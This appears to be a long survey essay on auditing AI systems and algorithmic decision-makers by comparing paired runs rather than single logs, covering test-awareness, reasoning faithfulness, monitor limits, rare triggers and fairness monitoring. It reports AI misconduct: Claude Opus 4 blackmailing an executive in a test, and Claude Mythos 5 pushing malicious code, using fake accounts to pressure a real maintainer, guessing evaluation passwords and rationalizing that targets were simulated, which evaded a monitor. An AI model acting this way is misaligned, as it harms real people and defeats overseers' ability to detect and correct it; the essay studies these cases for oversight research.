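*Same Action, Different Justification* describes a similar gap. Its benchmark consists of pairs of runs that end in the same action, such as a payment, but the agent was authorized to take it in only one of them. Three language models given only the final action scored near zero on cases testing whether the agent stayed within its delegated authority and on cases testing whether the chain of approvals was verifiable. The missing evidence was earlier in the same run, so a log with trustworthy records of those steps could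 supply it without a second run.

### Do real agents depend on what they should ignore?

Whether agents leak is a separate question from whether a monitor can see a leak. Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the calendar violation by alternating between two hidden reasons while keeping the free slots the same. They fixed the experiment's design in advance and required the agent to share slots in most runs, so that it could not pass by refusing to answer.

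The researchers' first analysis found a significant difference that persisted when they repeated it. When they read the replies, they saw that the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions. Their software had been counting a word that happened to appear in different phrasings. After correcting this, they found no violations in 80 episodes, which puts the violation rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence for the prompts they tested. Eighty episodes could still miss a small shift in how often the agent offers each slot. In two smaller tests of ten runs each, the agent also ignored an injected instruction to forward data and stayed within the narrow consent it was given.

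Agents that share a memory among users are more concerning. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o agents on the same task with and without an earlier user's conversation in the shared memory. Two sets of tasks involved questions about hospital databases, and a third took place in a Slack workspace. In one example, a user explains that by "last year" they mean the past 12 months. When someone else later asks how many patients there were last year, the agent applies the first user's definition without saying so and answers 2 instead of the correct 0.

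The earlier conversation changed the result in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the set of tasks. The researchers wrote the earlier conversations to include conventions that would cause errors elsewhere and chose later tasks on related subjects, so these figures don't measure the rate in ordinary use. The harm they measured was a wrong answer, and no secret leaked. But they compared runs with the same question and different data from another user, as the privacy formula requires. They were also a different team, and they tested agents with a working memory, which Xu's tests lacked.

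Yang and colleagues also had a language model remove such conventions before the agent stored a conversation. This reduced the rate from 57% to 6% in the Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the hospital databases, where the memory also held code the agent had written for earlier users.

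## Paired tests and case reports on concealed behavior

Yang and colleagues could measure the effect of an earlier user's conversation because they ran the same task with and without it. An auditor looking for concealed behavior has to vary something else, usually the cues that might let the system detect that it is being tested. Concealed behavior here means behavior that depends on a condition that stays fixed within a single run, whether or not there is any intention to deceive. The model from the first section that writes type hints only during evaluation fits this definition, though the behavior is harmless.

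An assistant that follows its instructions only when it sees a test notice leaves the same log in the test condition as one that always follows them. A clean log from that condition therefore does not, by itself, show how the assistant behaves without the notice. A thousand such logs are no better than one for telling the two assistants apart, because every log contains the notice. They are evidence that the assistant does not often misbehave during tests, but to extend that result to ordinary use, the auditor has to assume that the notice makes no difference, which is what the audit needs to establish.

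### Diesel cars and the official test

The best-known case of this problem is the diesel emissions affair, which did not involve AI. For more than ten years, manufacturers sold millions of diesel cars with illegal software that reduced pollution properly only under test conditions, so the low laboratory readings were accurate but did not reflect emissions on the road. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) blame the test procedure. The European Union used a single test, in which a car on rollers in a laboratory had to follow a precisely defined speed profile, the New European Driving Cycle. Because there was only one profile, manufacturers could easily write software to recognize it.

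Biewer and colleagues call this "software doping" and describe a way to test for it by comparing the official drive with slightly changed ones. The manufacturer and the user first agree on a contract that states which drives are standard, how to measure the distance between two drives and between two emission readings, and how large each distance may be. For a deterministic car, the requirement, called robust cleanness, is:

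`if d_in(i[j], i′[j]) ≤ κ_i for all j ≤ k, then d_out(o[k], o′[k]) ≤ κ_o`

Here i is the official speed profile, i′ is the changed one, and o and o′ are the corresponding emissions. As long as the changed drive has stayed within κ_i of the official one, its emissions must stay within κ_o of the official emissions. Noninterference would require identical outputs, which makes no sense for an engine working slightly harder.

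A contract might allow speeds to differ by 10 km/h and emissions by 50 units. A car that emits 60 units on the official drive and 75 on a changed one passes, but a car that emits 60 and 400 fails, and its two runs are a witness pair. A car that emits 400 units on both drives also passes, because its emissions don't change. An ordinary limit on emissions in a single run would catch that car, so a regulator needs both rules.

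If κ_i is too small, the software may still recognize the changed drive as the official one. If κ_i is too large, the manufacturer may have an honest explanation for the difference in emissions, since a car that accelerates much harder will pollute more.

Real emissions also vary between identical drives. For such systems, Biewer and colleagues require that every possible result of the changed drive has a close match among the possible results of the official drive, and vice versa. Because this requirement alternates quantifiers (for every result, there exists a match), two measurements cannot strictly prove a violation. In practice, a regulator who sees 60 units on every official drive and 400 on every changed one would conclude that the requirement was violated without waiting for a match.

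Endless drives fall within the tolerance, so the method searches for those most likely to break the requirement. Biewer and colleagues also build a fairness monitor on a related definition.

AI auditors can also use tests that are close to the official one, but they have no unit like kilometers per hour for measuring how close two prompts are. Changing one word in a prompt may make no difference or may change the whole task, and someone has to judge which it is.

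### The same task with and without a cue

In the simplest paired test for an AI system, the auditor gives the same task many times, includes a test notice in a randomly chosen half of the runs, and compares how often the system misbehaves with and without it. Because the runs are chosen at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the notice.

Some of the most quoted figures come from a weaker design, in which researchers sort the runs afterwards by what the model wrote. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 play an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had access to compromising messages about an executive. They also asked it to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said the situation was a test.

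The gap is large, but each run's group depended on what the model said it believed. The belief that the situation was real may have made blackmail more likely, or something else in the run, such as how closely the model had read the emails, may have affected both the belief and the behavior. A log of stated beliefs cannot distinguish between these explanations, however many runs it contains.

The direction of the effect also depends on what kind of test the model believes it is in. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) distinguish the belief that the surroundings are simulated from the belief that someone is checking the model's conduct. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people, so the test overstates the danger. The test understates the danger if the model behaves better than usual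 because it thinks it is being checked. A "this is a test" notice could produce either belief, so an auditor who finds no difference may have measured two opposite effects that cancel out.

### Does the written reasoning mention the hint?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors often read it to find out why a model did something. Researchers can use a paired test to check whether this reasoning is a reliable guide. They ask the model the same multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

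In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues ran this test with six kinds of hint, such as a remark about which answer the user prefers or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages should not be applied to current models.

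The test works because the researchers detect the hint's influence by comparing the two runs, not by reading the model's reasoning. Someone who had only the hinted run would see a plausible argument for an answer and no sign that the model would have chosen a different answer without the hint.

### Replaying an attack on a real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was deliberately on, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses for its general-release models were off. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, then used fake accounts to pressure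 the project's maintainer, a real person, to accept it. The maintainer did not accept it, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The log records these actions in detail but does not show why Mythos 5 took them. The agent had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", so it may have mistaken them for characters in the exercise. Alternatively, it might have attacked them regardless of what it believed about them. Better evidence that they were real would have stopped the attack under the first explanation but not the second. The original run contains only one set of evidence, so it is consistent with both. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, could not determine what the agent had believed.

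AISI's follow-up, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), appeared on October 23, and Järviniemi and colleagues give the details in the accompanying technical report. They tested the explanations by replaying the run with changed information:

1. A long agent run outgrows the amount of text a model can read at once, so software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading terms such as "persona" with neutral ones.
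2. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet connection was real.
3. In one set of runs, they let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access made up the results of its actions, so nobody could be harmed.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise permitted it.

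They ran the third step 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16.

| Information in the summary | Mythos 5's answer when asked | Mythos 5's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 clarifications | Begins to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope | Continues the attack |
| 16 clarifications | Usually answers that an attack would be harmful and out of scope | Continues in 25 of 25 runs |
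| 16 clarifications and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | Not part of this comparison | Continues in 3 of 25 runs |

These results count heavily against the simple version of the first explanation. The clarifications changed the model's answers but not its conduct. Twenty-five runs are few, but if Mythos 5 continued less than 89% of the time under these conditions, the chance of seeing it attack in all 25 would be less than 5%. The explicit ban made a large difference, although with only 25 runs the rate under the ban could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such a ban would normally appear in the user's or operator's instructions, where a model might give it more weight than in a summary.

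The results do not prove that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking a real person, because the answers and the attacks come from separate runs. To link the two more closely, the researchers also paused after every turn in the 25 runs that had 16 clarifications and asked about the maintainer. As the task went on, Mythos 5 answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although nothing it had learned supported this. Its view of the maintainer seems to have shifted to fit what it was doing.

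Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it argued in 90% of its answers that the maintainer was fake because the project contained a file with instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers keep such a file. In about a third of its answers, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although the year was 2026.

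The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. This is good evidence of motivated reasoning, but the claim that a model believes what is convenient is about how two runs compare. A more direct test would keep the evidence about the maintainer the same and change only whether an attack would help with the task. If Mythos 5 judged the maintainer real when it had nothing to gain from an attack, the case for motivated reasoning would be much stronger.

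Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed the same gap between answers and conduct. They often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but shrank or disappeared for the others.

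The replays also start late, after Mythos 5 had already chosen its target and prepared the code, so they show what might have made it stop but not why it began. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the investigations found that early recognition of harm reduced attacks, but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. If this is right, the same 16 clarifications might have worked much better earlier.

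### Anthropic's assessment and the newer models

Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day, reporting that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic called the conduct in the main run "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It also examined the other eight runs. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of them, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer that ran the evaluation.

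The two organizations agree on most of the facts, but they worked from the same transcripts and discussed their findings with each other. Their agreement makes errors in reading the logs less likely, but it provides no evidence from new runs.

Anthropic had already tried a similar replay for an earlier incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told, wrongly, that they were in a simulation without internet access. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make clear that it was not a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. The false information makes the models' actions in these cases more excusable than in AISI's test, but the replay suggests that it doesn't fully explain them either.

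The organizations differ on why newer models behave better. AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises that each began with a summary of failed attempts. It counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and analyzed the reasons models gave for not trying.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
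|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped its newer models behave well. AISI considers this possible but cannot rule out that they did so because they recognized the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs, while the later Anthropic models raised it far more often.

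AISI's caution seems justified. A drop from 60% to 0% is far too large to be chance, but the newer models differ from Mythos 5 in both their training and their awareness of the test, and the 100 exercises do not vary the two separately. Separating their effects would require pairs of exercises that differ only in the details that reveal a test. If Opus 5.5 still refused when it showed no sign of suspecting a test, training would be the better explanation. Such pairs are hard to produce because nobody has a full list of the details that models notice.

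Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a rate of 0%, but the reasons GPT-5.5 gave in the table were mostly practical obstacles. Its clean runs are therefore weak evidence about what it would do if an attack were easy. The rate for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs before it reached the turn limit.

GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite difficulty. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the results of its actions were made up, so it might behave better with a real internet connection. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat its attacks as important evidence, because the exercise did not permit them even within the simulation. They also cite an OpenAI figure showing that such statements can be wrong: its models indicated that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of traffic from real internal use.

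### When one log holds direct evidence

A strong objection to this argument, probably the best one, is that an auditor often does not need a second run because a log can contain an admission. One run was enough for AISI to establish that Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code and used fake accounts, which broke the limits of the exercise whatever the model believed.

A log can also contain direct evidence of what the model considered. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in one log, the agent's own reasoning described the code-hosting site GitHub as "genuinely real". In a replay, Mythos 5 noted that a real user was active in a discussion before it considered posting a hidden instruction there. These passages show that the possibility of real people being involved did come up.

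A statement of this kind is the strongest evidence when it is specific, comes before the action and fits what the model then does. If a model writes, "This is a test, so I will follow the rules", an auditor has good reason to suspect that it would act differently outside a test. The statement doesn't prove the two-run claim, because the model might follow the rules even when there is no test. The auditor can check by replaying the run without whatever prompted the remark.

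Single sentences can also mislead an auditor. In AISI's exercises, the same run often contained both statements that online services were real and statements that they were simulated, so an auditor looking for either an admission or an excuse could find a sentence to support it.

The absence of a statement is much weaker evidence. In AISI's replays, models wrote about possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. A monitor that looked for such passages would have missed at least 43% of each model's attacks. A model's failure to mention a test is also weak evidence that it was unaware of one. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified one in 45% of cases. Some of that difference may come from the question, which could have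 prompted the model to consider the purpose for the first time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier model in the series privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

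How much silence is worth depends on how often the model would have spoken up. Take a model that mentions a hint 25% of the time when the hint has changed its answer, and never when it has not. An auditor who starts out thinking that influence is as likely as not reads the reasoning and finds no mention. The probability of influence falls only to

`0.75 / (0.75 + 1) ≈ 43%`

If the model mentioned such hints 90% of the time, silence would bring the probability down to about 9%. An auditor can therefore rely on silence only after measuring this rate with paired runs on the same model and a similar kind of task.

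Motivated reasoning makes misconduct harder to detect because the written reasoning then contains a justification instead of an admission. A monitor that accepts the model's account of the facts will repeat any mistakes in it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one of the company's own incidents, because the model had argued that its targets were not real.

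### Conditions that rarely occur

Sometimes nobody knows which condition matters, so the auditor has nothing to vary and can only hope that it turns up in the log. If a trigger occurs in a share p of runs, independently of one another, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

`1 − (1 − p)ⁿ`

For a trigger that occurs in one run in 10,000, a 95% chance requires

`n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956`

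or about 30,000 runs. With 10,000 runs, the chance is only 63%, so an auditor who has examined as many runs as it takes for the trigger to occur once on average will still miss it more than a third of the time.

This is the number of runs needed for the trigger to appear, but noticing its effect can take more. If the system misbehaves in only one in ten triggered runs, the number rises to about 300,000. If the monitor also misses half of the misbehaving runs, it rises to about 600,000.

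By the time of iTnews's report, AISI had searched around 40,000 past transcripts for similar conduct. A sample of that size has a 98% chance of including a trigger that occurs once in 10,000 runs, provided that the old evaluations could produce the trigger at all. If the trigger occurs only in real use, no number of test logs will contain it.

Anthropic's search for break-ins had a related problem, because its first scan missed a set of transcripts. That scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet during hacking tests, and it found three incidents. A fourth turned up later in the missed set. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, using a simple first stage to flag signs of internet access and Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The wider search found the same four incidents and no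 others as severe. The first scan would have looked thorough by the formula above, but the formula applies only when the runs come from the right population.

The limits proved for single-run monitors also apply to scans that read each transcript separately, however large the collection. According to Xu's summary, *Detecting safety violations across many agent traces* (Stein and colleagues, 2026) concludes from those limits that oversight should combine evidence from many runs.

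Giving a monitor more history may not be enough, however. Xu cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) on attacks that an agent spreads over a series of code changes. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes did substantially better than monitors that were only given more of the history. When the researchers combined it with other monitors, the share of gradual attacks that went undetected fell from 93% to 47%.

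Combining logs in this way cannot show how a system behaves under a condition that never occurred. Once an auditor has a specific trigger in mind, creating it takes far fewer runs than waiting for it to occur. For a deterministic system, two runs, one with the trigger and one without, can replace 30,000.

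## Observed decisions: measuring unfairness from a stream of logs

An auditor may have to wait 30,000 runs for a rare trigger to appear. Unfair decisions about loans or jobs are often easier to study in stored logs, because every applicant belongs to some group and every decision adds evidence. How much an auditor can learn from the log depends on the kind of fairness being measured.

Suppose a lender refuses a loan to a woman who once took two years off work to look after a child. Group fairness requires the lender to approve women and men at similar rates, so one refusal is very little evidence of unfairness. Individual fairness requires the lender to treat her like a man with a nearly identical application, including the two-year gap. Counterfactual fairness requires that the lender would have made the same decision if she had been a man, in which case she might never have left work.

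| Kind of fairness | What the auditor compares | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Approval rates of two groups | One long log that records each applicant's group |
| Individual | Decisions on two similar applicants | Two logged decisions, or a logged one and one made on purpose |
| Counterfactual | The applicant and a version of her from the other group | No log contains the second person, so the auditor needs a theory of how she would have differed |

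Replaying the woman's application with "female" changed to "male" tests individual fairness. It tests counterfactual fairness only if nothing else about her would have been different had she been a man. An auditor who believes that a man would have kept working should also remove the employment gap from the application. Two auditors who disagree about this can reach opposite verdicts on the same lender, even with full access to its system, and running the system more times will not show which of them is right.

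### Estimating a gap from one stream

The simplest measure of group fairness, demographic parity, is the difference between two approval rates:

`P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B)`

Another measure, equal opportunity, compares only the applicants who would repay. It is harder to calculate from a log, because the log doesn't show whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, note that researchers usually assume the true outcome becomes known whatever the decision.

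In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) estimate such measures from one long sequence of decisions, with a margin of error that narrows as the sequence grows. They model the lender and its applicants as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. An applicant arrives, the monitor records their group, and the lender approves or refuses the loan. The chain must keep returning to every state, so that applicants from both groups keep arriving.

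Under these assumptions, every decision about group A is another toss of the same coin, and every decision about group B is a toss of a second coin. One run can therefore hold thousands of trials, as in the one-run privacy audits, but here the trials depend on an assumption about the system. For demographic parity, the monitor works as follows:

1. It matches the first decision about A with the first about B, the second with the second, and so on. The matched applicants need not be similar, so this is not a test of individual fairness.
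2. It records 1 if the lender approved only the applicant from A, −1 if it approved only the one from B, and 0 otherwise.
3. The average of these numbers is its estimate of the gap.
4. It adds a margin of error on both sides. For n matched decisions and a chance of error of at most δ, the margin is

`√(2 ln(2/δ) / n)`

The monitor keeps a few counts instead of the decisions themselves, because the order of the decisions makes no difference under the assumptions. It reshuffles the past decisions at random when it needs them. In tests on simulated lending, it took an average of 13 microseconds per event.

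### A gap of five points

Suppose the log contains 1,000 applicants from each group, and the lender approved 60% of A and 55% of B. The gap is 5 percentage points. The usual textbook formula gives a standard error of

`√(0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022`

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 9.3 points. An auditor would conclude that the lender probably approves A more often.

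For the same log, the monitor's formula gives a margin of 8.6 points and an interval from −3.6 to 13.6. The interval includes zero, so the monitor cannot rule out equal rates. Its margin is wider because it holds for any number of decisions and allows for the greatest possible variation, whereas the textbook formula uses the variation in the log and an approximation that works well for large samples. If the measured gap stayed at 5 points, the monitor would need about 3,000 applicants per group to exclude zero.

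Both intervals are meant to be checked once, at a time fixed in advance. A monitor that updates its interval after every decision has many more chances to be wrong. Henzinger and colleagues show that with a fixed chance of error at each check, an interval like theirs will almost certainly miss the true value at some point in an endless run. An auditor who kept checking and raised an alarm the first time the interval excluded zero would eventually accuse a fair lender.

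They therefore offer a second margin that limits the chance of ever being wrong, however long the monitor runs. In the example, this margin is about 19 points, and it would take about 15,300 applicants per group to exclude zero. An auditor who plans a single check can use the narrower margin, but a permanent monitor with an automatic alarm needs the wider one.

None of these intervals explains the gap. The lender may be treating B worse, or fewer applicants from B may have met a reasonable income requirement.

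### What one run can represent

Henzinger and colleagues use two coins to show what a single run can leave out. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If someone picks a coin at random before each toss, heads and tails come up about equally often. If someone picks a coin at random once and keeps tossing it, heads and tails still balance on average over all possible runs, but each run is strongly biased. The researchers therefore define fairness by what happens in the observed run. Similarly, if a lender chose one of two biased models at random when it installed its software, its log could show that the installed model is biased, but not what the other model would have done.

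The monitor also needs to observe the system's state. In one test, it observed each applicant's group and the decision, but not details such as whether a borrower repaid. Decisions that look independent may then depend on one another through something the monitor cannot observe. To allow for this, it needs an upper limit on the mixing time, which is roughly how long the system's starting state continues to affect its behavior.

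The simulated lender had 171 states, and the researchers used a cautious limit of about 170,590 steps. After about 700 million steps, the estimate had nearly settled, but the interval still covered every possible gap, from −100 to 100 points. Narrowing the margin for demographic parity to 10 points would have taken about a trillion observations.

Much of the margin's width comes from the cautious limit. In a smaller test where the limit was known to be 7.45 steps, the general method gave 204.94 steps. Using the known limit instead makes the margin about five times narrower. An operator may therefore help an auditor more by stating how quickly past events stop affecting decisions than by supplying another year of logs.

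### When the lender or its applicants change

A long log can mislead if the lender's behavior changes. Suppose the lender approves 60% of applicants from A throughout, but 70% of the first 500 applicants from B and 40% of the last 500. The log again shows overall rates of 60% and 55%, even though the lender favored B by 10 percentage points at first and now favors A by 20.

An auditor can limit the estimate to the most recent decisions, but this makes it less precise. The last 500 applicants from each group give a gap of 20 points with a textbook margin of about 6. With the last 100, the monitor would react sooner to another change, but the margin would be almost 14 points.

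Cano and colleagues show that a monitor can't estimate long-run rates without some assumption about how the system changes over time. It can always calculate the exact rates in the log so far. But if one lender refuses its first million applicants and then approves everyone, and another refuses everyone forever, their logs are identical after the first million decisions. No monitor can determine the long-run approval rate from that log alone.

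A monitor can follow some changes if it knows their size. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank whose loans change its customers' credit scores. If the bank gives eligible people in a richer and a poorer group the same chance of a loan, more borrowers in the poorer group may still default. Their scores then fall, so a policy that looks fair at each decision can widen the gap between the groups.

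To track the difference in average credit scores, the monitor needs a rule for how each event changes the average. In a group of 1,000 people, if a repayment raises the borrower's score by one point and a default lowers it by one, then 200 repayments and 300 defaults lower the group's average by 0.1 points. The monitor subtracts the accumulated change from each new score to estimate the starting average, then adds the change back to get the current average.

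This works without knowledge of the bank's lending policy, which may change, but it requires a correct rule for how scores change. An auditor of a language model rarely has a comparable rule, because even the developer may not know in advance how an update will shift the model's decisions.

### FairMon on risk scores and content moderation

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that makes group fairness checks easier to write and displays the results as live graphs. An auditor can write a one-line demographic parity check that raises an alarm when two conditional rates differ by more than a chosen amount. The rates can cover the whole history or a recent window.

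When data are scarce, the tool can pull an estimate toward a preset value. An older version of one check starts each group as if it already contained 100 cases, 50 of them positive. If 16 of the first 20 real cases are positive, the estimate is 55% instead of 80%. This prevents some early false alarms, but it does not provide a margin of error like the one Henzinger and colleagues calculate.

One test used real data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Among people who reoffended within two years, the share with a high risk score should be similar across groups. FairMon raises an alarm if the shares differ by more than 10 percentage points, and it found violations. Because the check depends on whether a defendant reoffends, a court using it live could wait up to two years for the evidence about each defendant.

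The other test used a European Union database in which large platforms report their moderation decisions. In December 2025, the Google Play Store made over 90% of its moderation decisions on Italian and English content automatically. For German, the share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% on weekends. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that a shortage of moderators who speak certain languages may explain such differences. The weekend pattern fits this explanation, but the rates do not show that the store would have handled the same item differently in another language, because reports about German content may concern different problems.

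The published speeds are for loading data, not for the monitor's calculations. Loading one day of Instagram records, about 5.5 million, took an hour and 51 minutes. Requesting only the 380,000 or so relevant records from the database cut this to eight minutes. For a public database of this size, retrieving the data may limit a live audit more than the calculations do.

### Similar applicants, logged or made up

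Checking individual fairness requires pairs of decisions. The privacy formula compares only runs in which A supplies exactly the same input, but individual fairness also covers similar applicants, so a log is more likely to contain usable pairs. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) gives the requirement the same form as the rule for diesel cars: if the distance between two applications is at most ε, the distance between the decisions must be at most δ. When a new decision arrives, the paper's tool, Clemont, finds all earlier applications within distance ε and reports any that led to a different result. Like most cross-run monitors, it has to keep old runs, which is a drawback when they contain personal data.

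As with other "for all" requirements, a reported pair is permanent proof of a violation, but a log without such a pair does not prove that the system is fair.

The researchers tested Clemont on three standard data sets, using ordinary models from two earlier projects. The table shows the share of decisions that conflicted with an earlier one, and the time per decision with one of the search methods.

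| Data set | Decisions | Conflicts, first model | Conflicts, second model | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.30 ms |
| Adult | 48,800 | 0.1% | 23.2% | 1.21 ms |
| COMPAS | 6,200 | 1.8% | 55.4% | 0.49 ms |

The low rates on the German data may partly reflect how few people it includes, since fewer of them have a close match. Gupta and colleagues also found that training models to be fair reduced conflicts but did not always eliminate them.

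A high rate does not necessarily mean discrimination. If a lender requires a credit score of 650, it refuses someone with 649 and approves someone with 650, although the two are almost identical. Every rule with a cutoff on a continuous scale creates such pairs. The researchers suggest that experts review the reported pairs, which seems necessary for the monitor to be useful to a lender.

Biewer and colleagues use a more flexible requirement, in which the permitted difference in outcome grows with the difference between the applicants:

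`d_out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(d_in(i, i′))`

Their example is a hypothetical university whose software, P, scores applicants to a PhD program from their grades, a test result and the ranking of their last university. An employee has to reject everyone below a threshold unless she finds something wrong with the score. After each decision, a monitor makes up similar applicants, has P score them, and looks for a score difference larger than the rule f allows. For example, f might allow two points for each unit of distance between applicants. If the real applicant scores 48 and a made-up one at distance 1 scores 60, the 12-point difference breaks the rule.

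The search adapts the method they used for diesel cars. It can find a violation for the first applicant, when Clemont would have nothing to compare, but it requires permission to query the software. It also assumes that the software is deterministic, so a language model would need repeated queries. Some made-up applicants may be unrealistic, such as a person with excellent test results and failing grades. The software's response to that person is real, but the employee might reasonably ignore it.

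### Résumés that differ only in the name

Economists have sent employers matched résumés with different names at the top and found that White-sounding names got more replies than Black-sounding ones. To run the same test on an AI system, an auditor replays a decision with one input changed.

Matching makes the test much more precise than a comparison of rates. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 résumés, each once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. The system accepts 600 of the first set and 550 of the second, so the gap is 5 points, as in the lending example. Suppose also that 60 résumés succeed only with the A name and 10 only with the B name. The standard error is then

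`√(60 + 10 − 50² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0082`

and the 95% interval runs from 3.4 to 6.6 points instead of 0.7 to 9.3. The other 930 résumés get the same answer either way, so differences in qualifications no longer add noise. If the system is deterministic, each of the 70 résumés with two different answers also gives the auditor a witness pair. If it is not, some answers will change by chance, and the auditor has to rely on the imbalance between 60 and 10.

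These audits have become large. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), for example, used 24,024 pairs of Black and White applicants per model, and 48,048 pairs of men and women, to test at least a dozen language models. If the answers differed in 5% of 24,024 pairs, the margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points, so an audit of this size can detect a very small average preference.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarizes conflicting results from audits of this kind. One audit, with 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries, found that models favored White female-sounding names. Another found that hiring emails favored White over Hispanic applicants, but that the pattern depended on the prompt. Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names in applications for jobs, loans and medical care, and found no significant difference in any of their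 36 planned comparisons after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The correction matters. If a system is fair and each of 36 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

`1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 84%`

An auditor who tests many groups and reports only the largest gap will usually find an apparent disparity, even if the system is fair. But a negative result does not prove fairness either, because a small disparity may not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of groups tested.

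Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the choice between asking for a rating and asking for a ranking could affect the results about as much as the demographic differences did. One possible reason is that a model can give two equal résumés the same rating, while a ranking forces it to put one first. An auditor should therefore ask for decisions in the same form as the employer does.

### Where rates and pairs disagree

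Rates from a stream and results from matched pairs can both be correct and still support opposite conclusions. In these invented cases, each group has the same number of applicants, and the applications in each matched pair differ only in the name.

| How the system decides | Approved in A | Approved in B | Effect of changing the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| It approves everyone who is qualified: 60% of A and 55% of B | 60% | 55% | None |
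| 60% of A and 70% of B are qualified, but it refuses one in seven qualified applicants with a B name | 60% | 60% | 10% of B's applicants would gain from an A name |
| It favors A names for one job and B names for another, equally often | 55% | 55% | Some applicants gain and others lose |

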